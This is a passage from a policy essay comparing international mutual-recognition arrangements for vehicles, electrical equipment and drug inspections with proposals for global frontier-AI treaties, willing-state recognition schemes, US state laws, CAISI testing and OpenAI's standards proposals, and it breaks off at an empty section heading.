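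Under Article 4, a country that finds that approved products do not match the approved type or the regulation tells the authority that issued the approval, which must ensure that the fault is fixed. If the fault is technical, the issuing country must alert all the others, and any of them may ban sales in its territory until the manufacturer has fixed it. If the fault is not fixed within three months, the issuing country must suspend or withdraw the approval. It can extend this deadline by up to three months if no other country applying the regulation objects.

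This safeguard applies only to products that fail the regulation. A government that comes to think the regulation is too weak cannot use the safeguard to ban products that pass. It has to get the regulation amended or stop applying it entirely.

When a regulation does not cover a new technology and its requirements would rule that technology out, a country can grant an exemption approval if the other parties permit it by a four-fifths vote.

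### A lane-keeping system from Germany to Japan

One of the UN regulations, number 157, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and brake a car on a motorway until they ask the driver to take over. Germany and Japan both apply it. A German carmaker that wanted to sell a car with such a system in Japan would go through these steps:

1. The carmaker applies to Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. A testing organisation that the authority has designated tries the system on a track and on the road, and audits the company's safety analysis.
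2. The authority checks the controls at the factory and agrees a plan for repeat tests.
3. It grants the approval and gives it a number. The carmaker certifies that every system it sells is identical to the approved one.
4. The cars arrive in Japan. Japanese officials must treat the system as meeting the corresponding part of Japanese law and may not test it again before sale. They can ask Germany for the information on which it based its decision.
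5. If Japanese officials later find cars whose systems do not meet the regulation, they notify the German authority. They may stop sales while it deals with the fault.

Japan has accepted that the system is fit for sale, but its own traffic law still determines when a driver may look away from the road.

Mercedes-Benz completed the first step of this process in December 2021, when the German authority approved its Drive Pilot system under regulation 157. The approval had no legal force in the United States, which is outside the 1958 agreement, so the company had to certify its own compliance with federal standards there and deal separately with Nevada and California.

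### The 1998 agreement: shared rules, separate approvals

American law has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government tests samples from the market and can order recalls. The 1958 agreement is open to countries that use self-certification, but they must still accept foreign approvals, and the United States has never joined.

The United States instead led a second agreement on vehicle regulations, concluded in Geneva in 1998. China joined in 2000, and the European Union, Japan and India are also parties. The parties write global technical regulations together and adopt them by consensus, so any party present can block one. A government that votes for a regulation must put it through its own rule-making process, but it can still decline to adopt it domestically if it explains why.

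The parties to the 1998 agreement adopted their first global regulation, on door locks, in 2004, and the United States rewrote its standard to match in 2007. A carmaker can now design one lock for several markets, which saves engineering costs. It must still certify the car in the United States and obtain type approval in Europe, because the agreement does not require any party to accept another's approval. The other vehicle agreement provides for mutual recognition, but it does not include both the United States and China, as the 1998 agreement does.

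### The EU-US agreement of 1998

The European Union and the United States attempted something broader at about the same time. Their *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) combined a general framework with annexes for six sectors. It had high-level political backing and strong support from business leaders, who wanted one standard and one test accepted in every country. Some estimates put the savings above $1.5 billion. The agreement did not change either side's rules, and in most sectors it dealt with the competence of testing bodies. Each annex began with a transition period for regulators to build confidence in one another.

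| Sector | Planned transition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | In operation from June 2000 until 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never in operation; EU suspended it in 2003 |
| Medical devices | 3 years, later extended by 2 | Never in operation |
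| Drug-factory inspections | 3 years | Failed at first; in operation from 2017 under a new annex |

Correia de Brito and colleagues estimate that the three sectors that worked at the outset covered only about a fifth of the trade that negotiators meant to include. Telecoms went smoothly because international standards already dominated the market. Electromagnetic compatibility, which concerns whether a device disturbs other equipment, was similar. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 testing bodies for telecoms and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility.

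The boat annex worked in theory, but American builders had little use for it because they already dealt with European certifiers and preferred to keep doing so. The annex covered only safety, so when the EU added noise and emissions to its boat rules, the annex no longer matched them and fell out of use.

The electrical safety annex failed because the two sides disagreed over who should inspect European laboratories. European law let manufacturers declare their own low-voltage products safe, so American exporters already had easy access to the European market. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required independent laboratories to certify electrical equipment used in workplaces. Under the annex, OSHA was to rely on European authorities to inspect the European laboratories. OSHA insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, began charging for the work in October 2000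 and turned down applications that were incomplete or not in English. European officials thought this broke the agreement. OSHA also had a complaint, because the EU had forwarded applications from fifteen countries without much review.

In January 2003 the Council of the European Union (2003) suspended all the EU's obligations under the annex. The OECD study wrongly states that the annex was never suspended. OSHA later considered switching to the European system of self-declaration but declined (Safety+Health, *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*). Two decades after the suspension, Orgalim (2023), which represents Europe's technology industries, was still asking for a new agreement on machinery and electrical equipment.

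The medical devices annex involved another powerful American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It covered reports on manufacturers' quality systems and some product evaluations (FDA 1998), but excluded high-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, Correia de Brito and colleagues found the FDA unwilling to change its approach, while Europe relied on private certifiers or manufacturers' own declarations. Consumer groups sided with the FDA. TACD called the annex unacceptable because it moved a public duty to private bodies in another country. The regulators did not finish their confidence-building work even with two extra years, and by 2003 the annex had failed.

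Part of the trouble was that trade negotiators signed the agreement, but independent agencies, whose legal mission was safety, had to carry it out. The European Commission drew that lesson in a 2004 staff paper, which advised against any more traditional agreements with the United States and favoured agreements based on aligned rules. That year the two sides concluded a separate agreement on marine equipment with relative ease. It fitted the advice because it covers products for which both already follow International Maritime Organization rules.

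Correia de Brito and colleagues find that mutual recognition is easiest to achieve in lightly regulated markets, where manufacturers need it less because they can often declare their own compliance. The savings would be larger in heavily regulated markets, but there the two sides have to align their rules first.

### How drug inspections succeeded

Mutual recognition eventually worked for drug factories, a heavily regulated field, after an early failure. Regulators inspect the factories for good manufacturing practice, which covers matters such as hygiene, record-keeping and the control of each batch. The 1998 annex gave the US and the EU three years to decide whether their inspection systems were equivalent. The FDA wanted to examine each EU country's laws and practices and to hold joint training and inspections, but complained that it lacked the budget for the work. The two sides gave up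 in 2002 without agreement.

Conditions were better when they tried again in 2014. More of America's medicines were coming from factories in Asia, so sending an inspector to a well-run plant in Europe left the FDA with one fewer for places it worried about more. In 2012 Congress had expressly allowed the agency to rely on inspections by foreign regulators it found capable.

The assessment was laborious. FDA staff observed audits under an existing EU programme, in which inspectors from some member countries audit the inspectorate of another. They also reviewed national laws, inspection reports, training and rules on conflicts of interest. The FDA judged each national regulator separately because EU law leaves countries some discretion in how they apply common requirements. The EU had only one American agency to assess, the FDA, and recognised it in June 2017.

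That autumn the FDA accepted its first eight European regulators, from Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom (JD Supra's *FDA to Rely on Drug Inspections*). The others followed in batches. According to RAPS's *Germany joins EU US GMP mutual recognition pact*, either side could have ended the arrangement if the FDA had not finished by 15 July 2019, though some extension was possible. Slovakia, the last of the 28, qualified on 11 July. The whole process took five years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

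The US-EU agreement on good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections immediately let manufacturers stop retesting American-made medicines on arrival in Europe, as Brennan (2019) reported in *US and EU Fully Implement Mutual Agreement on GMP Inspections*. Regulators on both sides could send inspectors elsewhere. But each side can still inspect in the other's territory at any time, and the FDA is only "expected" not to duplicate a recognised authority's work, according to the trade article *No more FDA Inspections in the EU*.

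Trust in one field also did not carry over automatically to the next. When the two sides extended the arrangement to veterinary medicines in May 2023, the FDA at first recognised the regulators of only 16 EU countries, although every EU country had already qualified for human medicines, according to the EU's medicines agency (EMA, 2026).

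## The case for a global AI treaty with opt-out standards

American and European drug regulators spent years building trust before they relied on each other's inspections. Supporters of a global AI treaty would rather begin with the rules. They want states to agree on common safety standards for frontier AI and to update them by tacit acceptance. Their case rests on four claims:

1. Frontier AI risks cross borders, so no country can protect its people by regulating alone.
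2. States can settle the aims in a short treaty and leave the technical rules to annexes.
3. Opt-out revision can keep the annexes current, because a state that is content with a change need do nothing.
4. Access to other members' markets gives states a reason to join and to comply.

Different writers supply different parts of this argument, and they do not all want the same treaty.

### Risks that cross borders

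The claim that AI risks cross borders has the widest support. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities argue that national regulation may fail to manage AI risks even inside the country that adopts it, because foreign models and their effects still reach people there (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023). Competition makes this worse because governments that fear falling behind hesitate to impose safety rules on their own companies.

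None of that proves the treaty has to be global. Most frontier developers are in two countries, so an agreement between the United States and China might deal with most of the risk with far less diplomacy. The best reply is that such an agreement would not last. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, but the point also applies to ordinary safety rules, because rules that bind two countries' companies would cover less and less of the field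 as others caught up. The estimates are rough, and they show that membership must eventually be broad, but not that every country has to join at the start.

### Aims in the treaty, rules in the annexes

The legal design has had less attention than the institutions. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI criticise most proposals for new AI bodies for skipping the question of how to write the treaty. They prefer a framework convention, which leaves the details to later agreements called protocols, to a separate treaty for each problem with no standing system to connect them. Singapore has since proposed a treaty of this kind. They acknowledge that many framework conventions have achieved little, so they recommend a hybrid with a wide scope but also specific obligations, and mechanisms to carry them out, on matters where states already converge.

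However, a protocol is itself a treaty that each state has to ratify, so a framework convention solves the updating problem only if its drafters put the technical rules in an annex and let a committee revise it by an easier procedure. The ozone treaties have this layered structure. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer set out general duties, the Montreal Protocol added controls on chemicals two years later, and the parties have tightened those controls through adjustments ever since.

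Ho and colleagues describe four bodies that could surround such a treaty:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would work out what scientists agree on about risks and benefits, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, run jointly by governments and companies, would widen access to advanced AI.
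- An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and computing power for safety research.

The governance organisation would be the natural body to maintain the annexes, and the commission would advise it when the science had changed. Ho and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that shared access to AI could also persuade states to join. They acknowledge that states may see little reason to take part in the governance organisation, that the risks may change faster than its standards, and that its scope could be hard to keep within sensible limits.

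Splitting a treaty's aims from its technical rules is risky because technical rules can be highly political. Suppose an annex required a government licence for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Lowering that threshold would look like a minor technical change, yet it could bring dozens of companies under licensing, and a parliament that had ratified the aims might never vote on it. Drafters can limit this risk by restricting what an annex may contain, as SOLAS does by keeping its survey rules out of the opt-out procedure, or by requiring larger majorities for sensitive changes. However, an annex cannot create agreement on aims. Governments that adopt fire-safety rules for ships already agree that fires should be prevented, but they do not yet agree on which AI capabilities are too dangerous to release.

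### Keeping the annexes current

The case for opt-out revision over ratification is strong. The rule on lost containers, adopted through an opt-out procedure, entered into force 19 months after the vote, while enlarging the ICAO Council, which required ratification, took 12 years. Environmental lawyers have used the same reasoning for decades. *Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, notes that many scholars want adaptable treaties in this field because scientific knowledge advances quickly.

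AI changes faster than atmospheric chemistry, though. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a group of mostly Chinese experts, points out that global rule-making takes years while AI systems change monthly or even weekly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, it would fall about sixfold in the 19 months that the container rule needed. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which would not affect a limit counted in arithmetic operations, but better training methods would steadily weaken such a limit. Supporters can answer that treaty drafters choose the waiting period, which is three months at ICAO, and could add an emergency procedure.

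MIRI's researchers have drafted a treaty with both an emergency procedure and a revision clause. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of destroying humanity, so the treaty is much stricter than most supporters of safety standards would want. They acknowledge that they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration. It is still worth reading closely, because few AI treaty proposals include a revision clause.

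They published one version as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under paragraph 5 of Article XIV, if the treaty's Executive Council recommends an amendment to all parties, the amendment counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Silence counts as consent, as in tacit acceptance, but under the MIRI draft a single rejection defeats the amendment for everyone, while under SOLAS a lone objector exempts only itself.

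Paragraph 4 requires all parties to accept an amendment, and the draft does not explain how that fits with the 90-day clause. The most likely reading is that the clause is a faster way to reach unanimity, with silence counting as formal acceptance. Its wording closely resembles a clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was a model for other parts of the treaty. The convention's clause, however, covers technical and administrative changes, and a single objection sends a proposal to the conference of all parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. MIRI's version covers the articles of the treaty and has no such second stage.

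The drafters deliberately made the treaty hard to amend. They explain in their notes that they want to protect it from short-term pressure to loosen its limits. Giving every party a veto does that, but it also lets any party stop the others from tightening the treaty.

Technical limits follow a different route, with no veto or opt-out for the parties. The Executive Council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. It tries for consensus, but after 24 hours it can decide by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could change a limit on AI training for the entire membership. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical staff can change certain limits immediately, for up to thirty days. The Executive Council's power resembles the ICAO Council's power to adopt standards, except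 that the parties cannot file a difference.

MIRI also published the treaty as the research paper by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) dates to November 2025. The two texts have very different revision rules.

| | Website draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council | The United States and China at first; others may join |
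| Who changes technical limits | The Council, by majority | The treaty's technical body, unless the Council vetoes the change |
| Who amends the articles | All parties; one rejection within 90 days blocks | The Council, by consensus |
| What an ordinary party can do about an amendment | Reject it, or withdraw from the treaty | Recommend something else, or withdraw |

Scher and colleagues do not include the 90-day clause in their paper. They argue that the agreement will be more flexible if fewer states have to approve a change, and that the United States and China are the two whose participation matters most. Any other state that joined would accept in advance whatever those two later agreed. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Few governments seem likely to sign that without heavy pressure.

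Neither text therefore contains opt-out standards in the SOLAS sense, probably because the drafters believe that one superintelligent system built anywhere could kill everyone, in which case exempting even one state would defeat the purpose. Ordinary AI safety standards face a milder form of the same problem. An opt-out on fire detectors mostly endangers the objecting state's own ships, but an opt-out on testing models for biological-weapons assistance could endanger everyone, especially if the objecting state is home to a leading developer. Supporters of opt-out standards have to decide which rules would still work with exemptions, and for the rest they need either unanimity or a way to deter states from opting out.

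### Trade as a reason to join

Trade could make exemptions expensive. The most detailed plan for using it comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify the countries that enforce them. It would not certify companies or models. For a country with a frontier developer, say South Korea, the plan would work roughly as follows:

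1. South Korea passes a law requiring licences. As an example, Trager and colleagues suggest licensing models trained with more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) arithmetic operations, companies that train models on a large scale, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Before training begins, the developer tells the Korean regulator about its methods, data and hardware. The developer or an outside body then assesses the risks, and the regulator sets conditions on access to the finished model.
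3. The IAIO audits the Korean system. It checks the law and also whether the regulator can enforce it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, judges countries in a similar way.
4. Once certified, South Korea can sell AI products to other participating countries and buy advanced chips from them.
5. To keep its certificate, South Korea must itself refuse AI products from uncertified countries.

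Trager and colleagues present the last step as an optional way to strengthen the plan. A government that punishes a rule-breaker usually loses trade and goodwill, so each government hopes that another will do it. Under the optional condition, a government that was lenient toward an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcement only by organising. Trager and colleagues concede that the stronger version would need more political will to launch. If a major market left, others might follow, and the condition could collapse.

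National regulators would inspect companies, because international inspectors inside a leading laboratory might pass its secrets to a rival. A state without the expertise could ask the IAIO to do the technical work and keep the power to punish for itself. To show the value of outside inspection, Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, who once ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Blix compared its work to a lift company's inspections and doubted that people would have as much trust in a sign saying the owner had checked the lift. The comparison counts against the plan for national inspection, since the United States and China would be inspecting their own companies. Other governments could assess those regulators, as the United States already assesses foreign aviation authorities, but they would not inspect the laboratories themselves.

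Secrecy also complicates the writing of standards, because the IAIO would need to know how the newest models work and states may not want to share that. It could follow the IAEA, which lets a state brief the director general and a few staff in private. Alternatively, a state could recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, though Trager and colleagues expect that to be less persuasive. Under tacit acceptance, a government could then be bound by a standard whose justification it had never seen.

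Trager and colleagues do not include tacit acceptance in their plan, however, and leave states to negotiate how the IAIO would adopt standards. They suggest board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, and mention weighted voting and consensus as other ways to keep powerful states involved. They also think the IAIO could work without a treaty, since members would enforce its standards through their own trade laws. Their most encouraging precedent is FATF, which has no founding treaty, yet 76 per cent of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They caution that its effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

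That record weakens the case for an AI treaty. If market pressure can get standards adopted, governments could skip years of ratification. The strongest reply is that market pressure lasts only as long as the policies behind it, and a new government can drop a trade rule more easily than it can leave a treaty. Opt-out revision also needs a founding treaty if it is to create legal duties, because states must first consent to the procedure. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Those with enforcement tied to trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. This finding favours adding trade conditions to an AI treaty, but it does not support treaties in general.

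The plan is weakest on cross-border trade involving software. Trager and colleagues want participating states to ban goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. A government can order app stores and cloud providers not to offer a particular model, but it has no obvious way to know whether a foreign furniture maker used that model to design a chair. People can also copy a model with published weights without buying anything. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to evolve. Banning sales of the model itself looks feasible, but banning goods whose supply chains include it does not, at least for now.

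Trade law is a smaller obstacle to the plan. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let governments restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A tribunal would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributed to it, how much it restricted trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think a well-designed ban based on international standards would probably pass.

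Proponents may be too optimistic about certifying countries instead of companies. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries without certified programmes for protecting sea turtles. One reason was that the ban excluded shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if the country lacked a certificate. A developer with excellent safety tests in an uncertified country could make the same complaint. In 2001 the Appellate Body accepted a more flexible version of the American rule, so an AI treaty could probably survive a challenge if it let such developers qualify another way.

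### Copying aviation and shipping

A broader objection to the whole approach is that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models", as the World Internet Conference's experts wrote in November 2025 in a text republished as a research paper in November 2026. They argue that AI can act autonomously, keeps evolving and spreads across every sector, so its risks travel further and have less definite boundaries than those in older fields. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who co-led the project, also co-wrote the IAIO plan, so the objection is hardly a hostile one. Villalobos and Maas share the worry and warn of "inappropriate institutional mimicry".

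The objection is valid against wholesale copying but weaker against tacit acceptance. The World Internet Conference's experts themselves want to build on existing bodies, including ICAO and the IMO, and they recommend regular reviews of AI safety standards and mutual recognition of test results. Opt-out revision is a voting procedure that already works for subjects as different as ship design and disease control. AI lacks the resources that support the procedure, such as surveyors who can recognize a dangerous defect and long records of past accidents.

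Trager and colleagues rely too heavily on aviation's success when they note that worldwide accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training account for much of that improvement, and 1944 was a wartime year. Elsewhere, they credit most of the direct safety gains to national regulators, airlines and airports working alongside ICAO.

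Timing is a separate difficulty. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that major change in global institutions "requires crisis", as when the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Similarly, governments wrote the first SOLAS convention after the *Titanic* sank. FATF is a partial counterexample, because the G7 countries set it up quickly once France and the United States backed the idea, though no single catastrophe forced them to. Scher and colleagues propose having a text ready for when leaders decide to act. The Chicago Convention suggests how quickly negotiations can then go. Fifty-two governments, several of which brought drafts, negotiated it in little more than a month at the end of 1944.

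## The case for recognition among willing states first

A global treaty needs most governments to want roughly the same rules at the same time. Supporters of recognition among willing states would not wait for that. They want a few states with working regulators to start accepting each other's AI tests, audits or filings now, and to admit others as they build up their own expertise. For example, if an American office had checked whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Japan's AI safety institute would read the report instead of running the test again.

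### Why start small

Recognition needs no new international organisation. A regulator can often treat a foreign report as evidence on its own authority, and two agencies can sign an agreement without setting up a secretariat. Technical documents can also spread without a treaty. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, give the example of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Suppliers adopted it widely after an American executive order and the purchasing rules that followed. Wasi and colleagues propose a similar file for AI systems, with standard measures of bias, energy use and the origin of training data, which each regulator would assess under its own law.

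That precedent applies better to paperwork than to safety verdicts, because states can agree on a list of components much more easily than on whether a model is too dangerous to release. States that do without a treaty may still need legislation. American drug regulators could rely on European inspections partly because Congress had expressly allowed it.

Companies' favorite argument for recognition is that it reduces duplicated work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that do not know which frameworks to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Wasi and colleagues add that one country may class a system as low risk and another as high risk, and that the cost of repeated assessments falls hardest on small firms. Google's charitable arm funded *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, and Google would gain from simpler rules, but the complaint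 is plausible.

For frontier models, there is also a safety reason to avoid repeating tests. The most sensitive tests need scarce specialists, sometimes with security clearance, and a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Each additional government that obtains such a version adds another place it could leak from. But a second tester may catch what the first one missed, which matters more while testing methods are new. Few governments yet require an outside body to test frontier models, so for now mutual recognition would mostly save paperwork.

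The best argument is probably that regulators learn to trust each other by working together, as American and European drug inspectors did. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends a similar order for AI: exchange methods, evaluate models jointly, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". Most of its contributors are Chinese, so support for building up to recognition in steps is not limited to the West.

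A small group should also be quicker and more expert than a large one. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that might write AI safety standards together, and rates them as follows:

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, EU, UK, Japan and South Korea | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
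| The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A globally inclusive group, like the membership of the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) |

The ratings are the paper's own judgements, not measurements, and the paper recommends using all three groups in parallel. The paper is also about writing standards, which has to happen before recognising finished approvals.

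### What there is to recognise in late 2026

The most explicit provision in law is Article 39 of the EU's AI Act. It allows a testing body in another country to do the work of a European one if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent level. In the preamble, EU lawmakers ask the Commission to pursue such agreements. Like most of the 1998 EU-US agreement, these would recognise a foreign body's competence to apply the importing side's rules. Article 39 covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices or recruitment, but outside bodies have a limited role because developers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists.

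Article 39 has no equivalent for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. No outside body, European or foreign, certifies those models for the EU. Developers evaluate their own models under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office, which can also run its own evaluations or appoint independent experts to do so. The office could consider a British or American test report as evidence, but the Act does not require it to accept the result in place of its own.

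Many developers use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Developers of the most capable models who sign it must write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each covered model and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A signature gives a foreign regulator little to recognise, because it shows only that the company has accepted the commitments. The model reports would be more useful if the company or the AI Office were willing to share them.

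In the United States, the states have moved first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how it takes account of national and international standards, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rule, and does so, satisfies California's reporting requirement. This recognition clause covers only incident reporting and only federal rules, so a report filed with the EU would not count.

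New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Illinois went further with a law signed in July 2026, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first from any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits do not start until 2028, but an independent audit is a better candidate for recognition than a company's own filing, because a foreign regulator can ask who the auditor was and how the work was done.

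Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presents the three state laws as a move towards a common baseline and the groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. Chris Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. The laws do resemble each other, but some of the details that matter for recognition differ, especially between America and Europe:

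- **Which models count.** The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties and fall outside California's definition.
- **How fast to report.** New York allows 72 hours for a critical safety incident and California usually allows 15 days. The EU code's deadlines for a first report run from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.
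- **What to report.** If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, a signatory of the EU code would have five days to report it. In California, the theft of weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury.

None of these differences would be hard to negotiate away. Until that happens, a regulator that accepted a foreign incident report in place of the one its own law requires would not hear about some of the incidents that law covers.

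Companies have begun to address separate jurisdictions' rules together. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI wrote a single framework document that responds to California's law and also cites the EU code. This spares OpenAI some drafting, but each regulator still reads and judges the document separately.

The federal government has the opposite mix, with plenty of testing but no law requiring it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISI can evaluate their models before and after release, sometimes in classified settings, and the companies may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations,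 some on unreleased models. Any improvements the companies make in response are voluntary.

A foreign regulator could not treat a CAISI test as an approval, because CAISI does not approve or reject anything. The regulator could use the findings, but some of the evidence would be secret. This favours starting with a very small group of countries with which Washington already shares intelligence, above all Britain, which agreed with the United States in 2024 to develop AI tests together.

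A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is more easily accepted abroad because national accreditation bodies already recognise each other's work. A customer in Germany may give weight to a certificate from an accredited auditor in Singapore. The auditor checks whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and reviewed its own performance. The organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers and can leave out some of the standard's listed controls if it justifies the omission.

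An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows something about how a company is run, but it does not prove that any particular model is safe. Wasi and colleagues make a similar point about ISO 27001, the older information security standard. It covers how a company manages security, whereas AI regulators also need to know how a model behaves, and a model may respond to a new prompt in ways nobody foresaw at certification. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025 and has released many models since, but the certification does not show whether any of them would help an attacker.

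Mutual recognition saves work only when the host would otherwise require its own check. The EU has binding duties for frontier models but no third-party certification that other governments could recognize. The American and British governments have skilled testers but no general power to keep an unsafe model off the market, so they have no approvals to offer and no mandatory tests to waive. Recognition could begin with incident reports and test findings, and extend to approvals only once at least two governments issued them.

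### How ready countries are

The World Internet Conference's report also grades 24 countries on how prepared they are to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. One indicator combines mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries, so seven at most, had "relatively stable arrangements" on this indicator, meaning they received one of the top two of five grades. The report gives no overall scores or rankings.

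Even that modest figure overstates how much recognition exists. A country could earn the second-highest grade without recognising anyone's certificates. It needed joint investigations or similar cooperation with other countries on AI, rulings concerning foreign AI providers, and either a channel for cross-border disputes or a system for reviewing cross-border AI services. Only the top grade required recognition, and the test was whether the national accreditation body had signed one of the general international recognition arrangements, which also cover laboratories that test food or concrete. A country that had signed one and had a cooperation agreement on AI, but nothing else, would have received the lowest grade.

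The neighbouring indicators are a better guide to which countries could join a first group. More than 40 per cent of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for independent verification and continuing compliance review, and just under 40 per cent had them for adversarial testing and safety audits. That suggests about nine or ten countries could offer arrangements a partner could rely on. The researchers counted only what they could document, so some countries may be better prepared than they look. High-income countries did best overall, so a group chosen for competence would consist mostly of rich countries.

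### OpenAI's proposal

The most prominent version of the willing-states approach is OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, in the week of the UN General Assembly. It calls for a mechanism to make national and international standards for frontier AI complement each other, and for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. Its last section is headed "The United States should lead".

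Under OpenAI's proposal, AI safety institutes around the world would help set the standards, working through CAISI (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). Countries would classify incidents on a shared scale and agree how to track, report and respond to alignment problems, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. An OpenAI official told Curi that the standards should cover incidents in testing as well as in the real world. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) reports that the company also wants them to cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

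This is a plan for common standards more than for mutual recognition, but it would supply much of what recognition needs. A shared incident scale would remove mismatches like the current one between California and the EU. The institutes could also start work on it without new legislation.

The plan for the tests themselves is weaker. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, would give the US government institutions able to evaluate frontier systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique, points out that the evaluator in this framework "cannot block deployment". A foreign government that relied on such an evaluator would get a report on the model's risks, with no assurance that anyone had acted on it. OpenAI has since asked for more, with Lehane (2026) calling in *The AI policy window is open. We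 need to act* for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

OpenAI has also given different descriptions of which countries would take part. In May, Lehane suggested a global body that could include China and resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* describes letting "democracies and like-minded nations" share evaluations. These could be two stages of one plan, with the like-minded countries starting and China joining later, or two different plans. A government deciding whether to take part would want to know which.

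### Terms for those left out

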